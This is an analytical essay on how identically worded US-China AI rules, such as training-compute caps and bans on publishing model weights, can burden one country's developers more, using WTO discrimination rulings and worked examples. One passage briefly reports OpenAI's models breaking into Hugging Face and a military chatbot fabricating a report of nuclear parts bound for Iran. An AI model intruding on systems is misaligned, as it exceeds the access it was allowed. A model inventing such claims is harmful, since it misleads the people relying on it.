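# Equal AI rules with unequal effects on US and Chinese developers: how negotiators can judge and repair them

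## What the rules are and why equal wording may not mean equal treatment

An international rule on artificial intelligence can impose the same obligation on the United States and China, in the same words, and still burden one far more than the other. The usual example is a ceiling on training compute. Compute is the computing capacity, or number of calculations, used to train and run AI models, and a ceiling would forbid every developer to use more than a fixed number of calculations to train any one model. Suppose the ceiling is 100 units, the largest American laboratory was planning a model of 500 units, and the largest Chinese laboratory, which has fewer chips, was planning one of 50. The American laboratory has to drop its plan, while the Chinese one carries on and may even catch up. The limit "binds" the American laboratory, meaning that the laboratory would exceed it if the rule did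 not exist.

A restriction on releasing model weights would instead burden Chinese developers more. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. Once they are published, anyone can download, run and modify the model. If both countries banned publishing the weights of models above some level of ability, a company that sells access through its own service and never meant to publish would lose nothing. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba (with its Qwen models) and Moonshot (with Kimi) compete by publishing, so they would have to find another way to win users. Some American companies would lose something too, since OpenAI and Google have both released open models alongside their closed ones.

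Both rules have formal equality because they state the same obligation in the same words for every party. Both can also have an unequal effect, meaning that they burden one party's developers more than the other's. A rule's burden is what a developer or a country gives up because of it, measured against a baseline, the situation without the rule. Lawyers speak of de facto discrimination when an unequal effect is also unlawful, which is a much stronger charge. Almost every rule burdens some people more than others. A speed limit, for example, restricts owners of fast cars more than other drivers, but it is not unjust to them. Rules can also affect companies unequally. In September 2026, two American chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, asked the UN Security Council for shared rules on AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*,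 pointed out that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing and verification regime that the two executives were promoting.

### Compute, chips and weights

The unit for training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the compute for a training run at six FLOP for each parameter (each of the model's weights) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data):

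training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP to train. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count in the formula. A per-run cap sets a maximum for this total.

Chips determine how long a run takes. Nvidia's H100, which became the industry's standard for comparison, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak in the number format commonly used for training. Real training runs achieve well under that. At 40 percent of the peak, 10,000 H100s would finish the run above in about 17 days.

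Countries own many kinds of chips, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. A country with 100,000 H100s and 200,000 chips of half the speed has 200,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion is somewhat crude. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same peak speed, but it runs many large models faster because it has more memory and faster access to that memory. This matters for China, since the H200 was the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under American licences in November 2026, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

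Training a model and running it are separate uses of the same chips. Training produces the weights. Running the model, called inference, uses those weights to answer a question or carry out a task, and takes roughly two FLOP per active parameter for each token. One answer takes little compute, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can use more compute running its models than it used to train them. A per-run cap doesn't limit inference. It also lets a developer train any number of models, so long as each stays under the cap. A stock freeze, under which no country may add to the AI chips it already has, would constrain both training and inference. The boundary between the two has also become less clear, because much recent training consists of having a model attempt tasks and rewarding the good attempts, so a training run now includes a great deal of inference.

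An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. "Open source" is often used loosely to mean the same thing, although many open-weight developers do not release their training data and code. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. The developer of a closed model can refuse a request, suspend an account or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model once its weights are public.

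That loss of control has dangers but also benefits, as an incident in 2026 illustrates. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models. Roytburg reports that the models' safeguards blocked this work, and the team turned to an open model from China. Kristy Loke, a research fellow in AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper described the dangers in The Wire China after the May summit, writing that people with small compute budgets and varying expertise could adapt open models for harm, including in biosecurity and cyberattacks. They added that researchers anywhere can inspect an open-weight model to check whether it meets a standard, which they cannot do with a closed one.

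American developers have far more compute and sell their strongest models mainly as closed services. Chinese developers have less, partly because of US export controls on chips, and they publish the weights of many of their best models. So a compute ceiling seems likely to burden mainly American developers, and a restriction on publishing weights mainly Chinese ones, though the size of each burden would have to be measured.

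### Where the official talks stand

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, first during Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on that visit lists aircraft, soybeans, beef and rare earths, but does not mention AI. Loke and Casper nevertheless report that both presidents and their teams signalled interest in AI "guardrails" and agreed to further talks between the governments. American media had reported three AI topics on the agenda: unexpected behaviour of AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. Neither government confirmed the list. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody signed anything on AI.

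The item on non-state actors is the closest the reported agenda came to either of the two rules, but it is still quite different from both. Governments worried about who downloads a model can respond with testing, policing or better cyberdefence, without stopping its release.

Talks became more concrete in September, when Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI. In Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, Wang Zhiyuan connects the proposal to a near miss that CNN had disclosed two days before the New York meeting. An AI chatbot used by an American military analyst had produced a false report that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying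 nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst found the report baseless. Wang infers the connection from the dates, and neither government has drawn it publicly.

The summit ended on 25 September with two commitments on AI, a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' texts together. They match almost word for word, except that the American text has "super intelligence", or "SI", wherever the Chinese text has "AI". The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China's published version did not use it. The difference may be only a matter of taste, but it would be a serious defect in a binding rule,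 because an "SI incident" and an "AI incident" need not be the same thing.

Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Wang Zhiyuan reports that the two sides disagreed about this. They had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and China did not want one government to set the threshold alone. Even a duty to report incidents can therefore be equal in wording but unequal in effect, because whoever defines the trigger largely decides how often each country has to report.

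The two governments kept other disputes out of the talks. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that chip export controls were not on the agenda, according to Wang. China still sent its delegation, although three US government bodies had accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation earlier in September. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

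Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that, as part of the dialogue, the governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and set up the direct alert channel, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The plan included no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

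The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The only specific commitment came from Bessent, who told CNBC that the two leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including those on overseas data centres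 where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The two governments have not announced any commitment to cap training compute or restrict the release of model weights. Both rules are proposals by researchers and advocates. Delegations may have discussed them in private, but Trump's public position gives little reason to expect an American draft soon. On the morning of the September summit he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China agreed. Beijing sounds more willing, at least in general terms. In October, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" but did not name any. Loke and Casper propose a joint technical working group, which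 is milder than a ban. The group might later produce shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and eventually red lines for both open and closed models. They also warn that either country may be tempted to use safety standards against the other.

Both governments have already promised to be fair. The White House's account of the May summit bases the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", and Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity" in his November speech. Wang Yi has explained these terms most fully. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he says that fairness rules out seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", and that reciprocity means equal sovereignty, equal attention to each side's concerns and balanced cooperation. These principles may conflict, because equal sovereignty suggests one text for both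 countries regardless of the burden on each, while balanced cooperation suggests taking those burdens into account. A Chinese negotiator could cite balanced cooperation against a weights restriction, and an American could equally cite it against a compute ceiling.

A negotiator judging such a draft should begin with its exact wording and the baseline, because every later estimate depends on them. The negotiator then needs a test for discrimination by effect and a comparator, meaning the groups of developers, models or activities to be compared. The next step is to measure each country's burden and find a way to compare different kinds of burden, such as a cancelled training run and a lost user base. If a difference remains, the negotiator must ask whether the rule's purpose justifies it, and repair the rule if it does not.

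## Fixing the wording and the baseline

Two people who disagree about the burden of "a compute cap" may have different caps in mind or be comparing the same cap with different baselines.

### What the wording must settle

The wording must specify which act the rule regulates, the unit of measurement, the threshold, who is covered, and whether existing models and chips are exempt. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, faced all of these choices when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The technologies would join a catalogue that, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a larger number. The proposal covers only Chinese exports, so it is not a draft of a shared rule, but it shows how much the wording matters.

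The Chinese proposal regulates moving technology out of China. According to the ministry's explanation in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), this includes installing a restricted model on servers abroad, but not offering the same model to foreigners through an app, a website or an API (an interface for other software). An international rule in those terms would leave a company that sells online access unrestricted, while a company that delivers weights to its customers would need permission. A compute cap is also open to interpretation. "Training" may or may not include later fine-tuning, or the compute used to produce training data with another model. A developer could also split one large run into several small ones, unless the cap counts all the compute that went into the final model.

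The choice of unit affects which models a rule covers. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), the annex of the Chinese proposal would require a licence to export a large model if its training took 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) or more, if it had 2 trillion or more parameters, or if public evaluations placed it among the ten best models in the world when it was exported. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses only 50 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, yet the model reaches the parameter threshold if all its parameters count.

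A fixed threshold also covers more developers every year. The compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. At that rate, a developer whose largest run is 10²⁵ FLOP today would pass 10²⁶ in about 17 months. A top-ten ranking changes as the field advances, so a rule based on one can stop covering a model that hasn't changed.

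The phrase "every party's developers" leaves unclear whether chips that a Chinese company runs in Malaysia count for China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of the Nvidia H200 chips each Chinese buyer may acquire under its American licence have to stay outside mainland China. Suppose a Chinese company has 20,000 chips at home and 80,000 abroad. A stock freeze based on ownership would count 100,000 chips for China, while one based on territory would count 20,000. Rented chips raise the same problem, since the user and the owner may come from different countries.

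Exemptions can reverse a rule's effect. A cap that exempts finished models lets a laboratory keep selling a model far above the cap while forbidding its rivals to train an equal one. A stock freeze exempts existing chips, so it preserves the American lead in total compute, which AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) puts at roughly ten to one. Rules also need to cover unfinished work. MOFCOM exempts technology that is already public but requires registration of exports that were under way on 16 October. A training cap would need a similar provision for runs in progress.

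### One cap, three baselines

Suppose negotiators have settled the wording and, using invented numbers, the cap is 2 units of compute per run, the largest American run is 10 units and the largest Chinese run is 1. If the baseline is today's position, the United States loses 8 units and China loses nothing.

Suppose that China would have reached 4 units if the United States had never restricted chip exports. The cap takes 2 units from China measured against that baseline. But China is at 1 and would stay there if nobody signed the cap, so it is not obvious that the cap has taken anything.

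The two policies overlap, which makes it hard to say how much of China's loss the cap causes. Chip controls alone bring China from 4 down to 1, a loss of 3, and a cap added afterwards takes nothing more. If the cap came first, it would bring China from 4 to 2, and the controls would then take only 1. The total loss is 3 either way, but the cap's share is 0 in the first order and 2 in the second. Game theorists sometimes divide such a total by averaging each policy's share over the possible orders, which gives the Shapley value. Here it assigns 1 unit to the cap and 2 to the controls. This divides the total neatly, but a Chinese negotiator can't use it to see what signing would change.

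The controls already exist, so China's present shortfall comes from them, not the cap. If Washington lifted the controls while the cap was still in force, the cap would start to hold China back, keeping it at 2 when it could have reached 4. If the negotiators think there is a one in four chance of this, China's expected loss from the cap is half a unit. Trade tribunals face a related problem of causation when a measure and some other circumstance both contribute to a harm.

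The American figure might not have stayed at 10 either. IFP estimates that, while suppliers can't expand output, each new H200 made for China displaces better chips for American customers with 1.7 times its processing power. At that rate, China's 3 extra units would leave the United States with about 5 fewer, and the cap would then take about 3 units from the United States and 2 from China. The rate is unlikely to hold over several years, because manufacturers would have built more capacity to serve Chinese demand. Still, it is a mistake to restore China's chips in the calculation without adjusting anything else.

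The third baseline is each side's projected path. If both countries' largest runs grow fivefold, they reach 50 and 5 units, and the cap binds both.

| Baseline | US run without the cap | Chinese run without the cap | US loss | Chinese loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's position | 10 | 1 | 8 (80%) | 0 |
| No US chip controls, US run unchanged | 10 | 4 | 8 (80%) | 2 (50%) |
| Projected path, fivefold growth | 50 | 5 | 48 (96%) | 3 (60%) |

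China would reach the cap once its largest run doubled, which would take about five months at fivefold growth a year. If the run grew by only half, to 1.5 units, it would still be under the cap.

### The case for each baseline

Today's position is the easiest baseline to check, because nobody has to accept a forecast or decide whether American export controls are fair. However, using it means treating a gap that American policy helped to create as a natural fact, and judging a rule meant to last for years by conditions on a single day. This baseline suits Washington in negotiations over a compute cap, because Washington can point to a loss on its own side only and ask for something in return. It suits Beijing if the rule restricts publishing weights, since Chinese companies now publish many of their best models.

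A baseline without chip controls addresses a reasonable Chinese complaint. If the United States keeps China from reaching 4 units, it seems odd for American negotiators to say that China loses nothing under a cap of 2. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, and negotiators would have to choose which ones to leave out of the baseline. They could leave out only the chip restrictions of October 2022, or also the controls on chipmaking equipment, some of which date from 2018. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the chip controls. Without them, Chinese laboratories would therefore probably have had many more chips. But MERICS, a German research institute on China, notes that Beijing was already seeking technological self-reliance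 before the American controls made it a necessity. Beijing might have limited its purchases anyway.

This baseline helps China in an argument about compute but may hurt it in one about publishing weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) observes that a shortage of chips makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve users while also training their next models. Publishing the weights lets others run the models on their own chips. With unlimited access to Nvidia's products, some of these companies might have sold closed services instead, so a ban on publishing would have hurt them less. A negotiator who removes export controls from the baseline for one rule should remove them for the other as well.

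The projected path fits the definition of a burden best, since a rule takes effect in the future and its burden is whatever it stops developers from doing then. But this baseline also depends most on forecasts, and each government has a reason to exaggerate its plans. Even past production is uncertain. AI Frontiers contrasts an official American estimate that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025 with an estimate of about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. McGuire, though, reports that SemiAnalysis expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because Huawei was short of memory. On the invented numbers, the projected path suits Washington if the parties compare losses in units, because a loss of 48 is far larger than a loss of 3. Beijing would prefer percentages. The difference between the two countries' percentage losses is only 36 points on the projected path, compared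 with 80 against today's position.

I would use the projected path as the main baseline rather than average the three results. It should draw on a range of forecasts, and today's position can replace it if a rule lasts only a few months. The result without chip controls belongs in a separate column, as evidence on whether the starting point is fair. If China wants compensation for the controls, it can ask for that directly.

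The parties should also fix a reference date and list the policies they assume will continue after it. Otherwise either government could move the baseline in its own favour. Washington could tighten its chip controls just before signing, so that a cap would seem to burden China less. Beijing could put off its curbs on open models, so that a shared ban would seem to burden China more.

### Policies that move the baseline

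American chip policy has changed direction more than once. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and a Commerce Department rule followed in January. Officials decide on licences case by case, and total exports may not exceed half of what the maker ships to US customers. IFP estimates that the rule could allow up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could make itself in 2026. AI Frontiers estimates that the total could be as high as two million.

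Far fewer chips arrived. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler later pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Chinese buyers also needed Beijing's permission. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Chinese import approvals. James reported the first approved deliveries in August, and in September Stan found that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips that Washington had licensed.

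So "today's position" could mean the chips that American law allows China to buy or the much smaller number that China has received. The projected path also depends on why Beijing is reluctant. McGuire thinks that China's earlier refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better ones. If the same is true of the H200, imports could rise quickly after a bargain. If Beijing mainly wants to protect Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, imports may stay low, and the part of China's shortfall that results is Beijing's own choice. The range between these outcomes is wide. McGuire calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any one year until 2028 or 2029.

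China's policy on its own models matters in the same way for a weights restriction. If Chinese developers plan to publish ten models above the threshold but Beijing would stop six of them anyway, a shared ban prevents only four more releases. Such intervention looked like a serious possibility in July, when Chinese authorities discussed limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The risk-intelligence company RANE (2026) noted that the talks potentially covered both open and closed models.

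The October proposal was milder. New open releases would need a licence if they involve restricted technology, but 谢 and 黄 report that the ministry would grant it automatically and almost at once. Exporters already have to register, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). For now, a negotiator has little reason to subtract many releases from the Chinese baseline. The licensing system would still give Beijing a ready way to stop them later. Webster expects Beijing to do so only if security risks it cannot reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits, perhaps after a serious cyberattack or evidence that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

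Companies may also stop publishing model weights for commercial reasons. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, then went back to releasing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. A baseline drawn up between those two releases would have understated what Alibaba stood to lose.

The AI framework that the White House adopted in August 2026 leaves out open models. Companies may voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release, and the text rules out any reading that restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. A shared duty to test closed models would therefore change little for American companies that already cooperate, and more for those that don't. A shared ban on publishing weights would be a new restriction for both American and Chinese developers of open models.

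Some critics thought the framework had an unequal effect. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". But Washington has considered other measures against Chinese models, including requiring American companies that host them to guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches. The Commerce Department has also weighed putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would cut off their access to the United States unless they had a licence. If it did so before a shared ban on open weights took effect, those developers would lose some American users because of the listing, and a negotiator should not count that loss again as an effect of the ban.

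## Choosing a test for discrimination by effect

Once the wording and the baseline are fixed, a negotiator can ask whether a difference in burden amounts to discrimination. World trade law has the most developed cases on this question. The parties to an AI security agreement can borrow its methods, although it does not govern such an agreement and they would write their own terms.

Most of the cases concern Article III:4 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which requires a country to give imports "treatment no less favourable" than it gives to like domestic products. World Trade Organization (WTO) panels decide disputes first. The WTO's Appellate Body heard appeals until December 2019, when it no longer had enough members.

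In a typical trade dispute, one government regulates its own market and foreign sellers complain. The United States and China would write a shared AI rule together, and either could complain about it. Negotiators should therefore run each test twice, once for American developers and once for Chinese ones.

### Equal wording and whole groups

Trade lawyers have long accepted that identical rules can discriminate. In 1989, a GATT panel examining an American procedure for patent complaints against imports reasoned that identical legal provisions can treat imports worse in practice, and that a government might then have to apply different provisions to keep the treatment equal (quoted in Du, *‘Treatment No Less Favourable’ and the Future of National Treatment Obligation*).

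In *Korea–Beef* (2001), the Appellate Body dealt with the opposite situation. South Korea made shops sell imported and domestic beef separately, and the panel assumed that any distinction based on origin broke the rule against discrimination. The Appellate Body disagreed. It held that a formal difference in treatment is neither necessary nor sufficient for a violation, and that the test is whether the measure changes the conditions of competition to the detriment of imports. Korea still lost because its system had cut imported beef off from most of the shops that used to sell it. By this reasoning, giving American and Chinese developers the same cap or different caps would not by itself determine whether the rule discriminates.

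*EC–Asbestos*, from the same year, concerned a French ban on products containing asbestos. The panel had found a violation because imported asbestos products fared worse than French products made with substitute fibres. According to Diebold, in *Standards of Non-Discrimination in International Economic Law* (2011), the Appellate Body reversed this mainly because it did not accept that the two kinds of product were alike. The Appellate Body added that a complaining country must show that its like products, as a whole group, fare worse than the whole group of like domestic products.

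*US–Clove Cigarettes* (2012) is an example of such a comparison. The United States had banned flavoured cigarettes other than menthol to reduce smoking by young people. Nearly all the cigarettes it imported from Indonesia were clove-flavoured, while American companies sold menthol ones. The panel compared clove with menthol, but the Appellate Body insisted on comparing all like cigarettes from Indonesia with all like American cigarettes. Du explains that the wider groups did not change the result, because Indonesia exported few other cigarettes and the other American flavours had a small market share.

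The United States still had a chance to show that a legitimate distinction explained the harm to Indonesia, but it failed. According to the passage of the ruling reproduced in *The Cloves AB Report* (2012), flavouring attracts young people because it masks the harshness of tobacco, and menthol does the same. The exemption for menthol, more than the ban, made the law discriminatory. Negotiators should be equally wary of exemptions in an AI rule. Suppose a ban on publishing weights exempted copies that a developer gives to selected cloud companies. If American developers were almost the only ones to distribute models that way, the United States would have to explain why those copies are safer.

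### One loser or the group as a whole

These rulings favour comparing groups, but some have supported comparing individual products instead. Ehring (2001), who worked for the Appellate Body's secretariat, set out both approaches in *De Facto Discrimination in WTO Law*. Under what he calls the diagonal test, a rule discriminates if even one import fares worse than some like domestic product. Under the asymmetric impact test, it discriminates only if imports as a group bear a heavier burden than like domestic products as a group.

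Suppose each country has ten developers of advanced models, and a per-run cap stops the plans of four American developers and one Chinese developer. Under the diagonal test, the United States can complain because four of its developers must stop while nine Chinese developers carry on. China can also complain, because one of its developers must stop while six American developers carry on. If an open-weight ban stops two American developers and eight Chinese ones from publishing, both countries can again complain.

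Almost any rule that draws a line between products fails the diagonal test. Ehring points out that a rule can fail even if imports overwhelmingly get the better treatment, so China could challenge a cap that spares nearly all of its developers. The test still helps negotiators find out who loses from a rule, but not which country has the better complaint.

The asymmetric impact test gives a clearer answer. The cap stops 40 percent of the American group and 10 percent of the Chinese group, so only the United States has a complaint. The open-weight ban stops 20 percent of the American group and 80 percent of the Chinese group, so China has the complaint.

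Nobody has fixed how large the gap must be. In *Problematic Details of the Asymmetric Impact Requirement*, a chapter of the same paper, Ehring says that a rule is clearly asymmetric if it disfavours 90 percent of imports and 30 percent of domestic products, but not if it disfavours 59 and 55 percent. He finds no clear line between these cases. *USTR's View of Non-Discrimination*, a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, suggests that 60 percent against 40 percent would support a finding of discrimination, and that a wider gap should carry more weight.

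American employment law does have a numerical threshold, the four-fifths rule, which appears in guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. If one group passes a hiring test at less than 80 percent of the rate of the most successful group, the agencies will generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. An employer can still defend the test as necessary for the job. For an AI rule, the pass rate would be the share of developers it does not restrict. The cap leaves 60 percent of the American group and 90 percent of the Chinese group unrestricted, a ratio of 67 percent, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The rates under the open-weight ban are 20 and 80 percent, a ratio of 25 percent, which is also below it. Ehring's mild example has rates of 41 and 45 percent, a ratio of 91 percent, and passes.

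An American delegation may be reluctant to accept abroad a kind of test that its government has been abandoning at home. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, the American term for liability based on effects rather than intent. Employees can still sue, because Congress wrote that liability into the employment statute in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal it.

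A count of developers also ignores how much each one loses. For taxes, Ehring suggests a weighted average, which multiplies the share of products in each tax bracket by that bracket's rate and adds the results. A similar calculation works for a cap on compute. If four of the ten American developers each lose half of their planned compute, and one of the ten Chinese developers loses a fifth, the average loss is 20 percent for the Americans and 2 percent for the Chinese. Ehring warns that most regulations are harder to quantify than taxes. He also proposes requiring a larger imbalance to find discrimination where compliance is cheap, which seems sensible for minor duties such as filing a form.

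A rule can itself change the number of developers it burdens. France's asbestos ban ended French production of asbestos goods, so eventually only foreign producers were left to object. Similarly, if a ban led American developers to give up on open models, a later count would miss them, and the ban would seem more biased against China than it was. Counting against the baseline avoids this. But Ehring is right that a rule can become discriminatory for other reasons after it takes effect, so the parties would need to repeat the comparison as training runs grow.

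### The Dominican bond: is size the same as nationality?

A per-run cap burdens American developers more because the largest laboratories happen to be American, and one could argue that the extra burden comes from their size, not their nationality. The closest precedent is a dispute over a tax guarantee.

The Dominican Republic required every importer and domestic producer of cigarettes to post a bond of 5 million pesos, about US$110,000, to guarantee its taxes. According to the WTO's *Dominican Republic* (2005), an insurer charged the importer of Honduran cigarettes 84,000 pesos a year for the bond, about US$1,900. Two Dominican producers had larger market shares than this importer. A company that pays the same fee but sells ten times as many cigarettes pays a tenth as much per cigarette, so Honduras complained that the flat bond put its cigarettes at a disadvantage.

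Honduras also argued that the bond was pointless for importers because they paid the main cigarette tax at the border and so had no debt to guarantee, while domestic producers paid it the month after a sale. The Appellate Body accepted the panel's findings that tax officials could reassess an importer's bill for up to three years and could use the bond to collect other taxes, so the bond guaranteed possible debts for importers as well as domestic producers.

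The argument about cost per cigarette failed too. The Appellate Body held that a harmful effect on an import does not necessarily count as less favourable treatment if the reason for it, such as the importer's market share, has nothing to do with the product being foreign. It agreed with the panel that a fixed expense always costs small sellers more per unit. That difference is not less favourable treatment unless it alters the conditions of competition to the detriment of imports. The panel had estimated the importer's fee at 0.2 percent of the value of its cigarette imports in 2003.

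The cap passes this test if the test is read literally, because a Chinese laboratory that planned a training run as large as the largest American one would also have to cancel it, and a small American start-up would not have to cancel anything.

However, the effects differ greatly in scale. The European Communities, a third party in the dispute, argued that a negligible difference in cost does not affect competition. A cap that forces a laboratory to give up most of its largest planned run has far more than a negligible effect.

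The Appellate Body has also changed its explanation of the ruling. In a footnote to *US–Clove Cigarettes*, it wrote that the higher cost per cigarette had come from sales volumes, not from the bond. It also said that panels need not ask whether a harmful effect is related to foreign origin. Panels must now find a "genuine relationship" between the measure and the harm, a phrase from an earlier dispute over Thai cigarette taxes. Du calls this a sharp deviation, because almost all panels and experts had understood the Dominican ruling to require a link to origin.

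The two readings lead to opposite results for a cap. If the complainant must connect the harm to nationality, a laboratory's size is a good defence. If the complainant only has to connect the harm to the rule, that defence is much weaker, because the cap directly prevents a training run that would otherwise go ahead. The newer reading is not entirely convincing even for the bond. The importer paid the fee because of the bond, and its low sales made the fee heavier per cigarette, so both were causes. A cap and a laboratory's size are likewise both causes of harm. Calling either one "the" cause hides the decision about which kinds of difference a rule may ignore.

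China and the United States have already taken positions on this as third parties in the Dominican case. China argued that any less favourable treatment breaks the rule, however small, and that formal equality is no defence if treatment is worse in practice. The United States argued that differences in the bond's cost per unit did not in themselves prove less favourable treatment. In a dispute over a compute cap, each delegation would want to use the other's argument. Neither position is binding in security talks, but each side should expect to have its own argument quoted back to it.

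### When size stands in for nationality

Negotiators can separate the effect of size from that of nationality by comparing developers of the same size. If an American and a Chinese laboratory both plan a run of 500 units and a cap of 100 stops both, nationality has made no difference. Ehring considers this kind of comparison, which sets disfavoured imports only against disfavoured domestic products, and rejects it because nearly every identically worded rule would pass. Governments could then choose a neutral criterion that happens to sort products by country.

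France once used such a criterion to tax cars. The tax rose with a car's power up to 16 fiscal horsepower, and more powerful cars paid a flat tax several times higher. No French manufacturer made a car above that threshold. In *Humblot* (1985), the European Court of Justice held that the tax was discriminatory, even though it depended on a car's power, not its origin.

The position of a compute threshold deserves the same scrutiny. Suppose the largest planned Chinese run is 50 units and four American laboratories plan runs of 60, 90, 200 and 500. A cap of 55 would stop all four American runs and no Chinese one. If there is evidence that models become much more dangerous at about 55 units, the parties have a reason to set the cap there. Without such evidence, the cap resembles the French car tax. A cap of 300 would stop only one American run and would be less suspicious, even though it too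 would stop no Chinese run.

Negotiators should also ask why American and Chinese developers differ in size. The Dominican ruling treated the importer's small market share as a fact about the market. American laboratories have more capital and customers, but their lead also reflects US export controls, which explicitly depend on nationality and destination. This weakens an American complaint about a cap, because Washington would be defending a lead that comes partly from its own unequal treatment of Chinese developers.

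The same point helps China if the rule imposes a flat cost, the closest parallel to the bond. If every developer must pay $5 million to have a model tested, the fee is 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 5 percent for one earning $100 million. If the second company is small because it can't buy enough chips, its size is related to its nationality.

A rule that affects the two countries unequally only because their developers differ in size is not discriminatory. A charge of discrimination becomes plausible when the threshold tracks the gap between the two countries without a safety reason, or when one government has used nationality to keep the other's developers small and then relies on their size. A cap at a well-supported level would not discriminate against the United States, but it would still impose a real loss, and Washington could reasonably ask for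 something in return.

A ban on open-weight models raises the same issue, except that it affects companies according to their business model rather than their size. An American negotiator could say that the ban applies to any company that chooses to publish its weights, whatever its nationality. The panel in *US–Tuna II* reasoned in this way about American "dolphin-safe" labels. It attributed the effect on Mexican tuna to fishing practices, geography and marketing choices, but the Appellate Body reversed its decision in 2012. Ehring criticises similar reasoning by an earlier panel on American car taxes, which gave weight to foreign manufacturers' ability to build the favoured kind of car. He objects that switching production costs money and that a country's comparative advantage may lie in the kind of product a rule disfavours.

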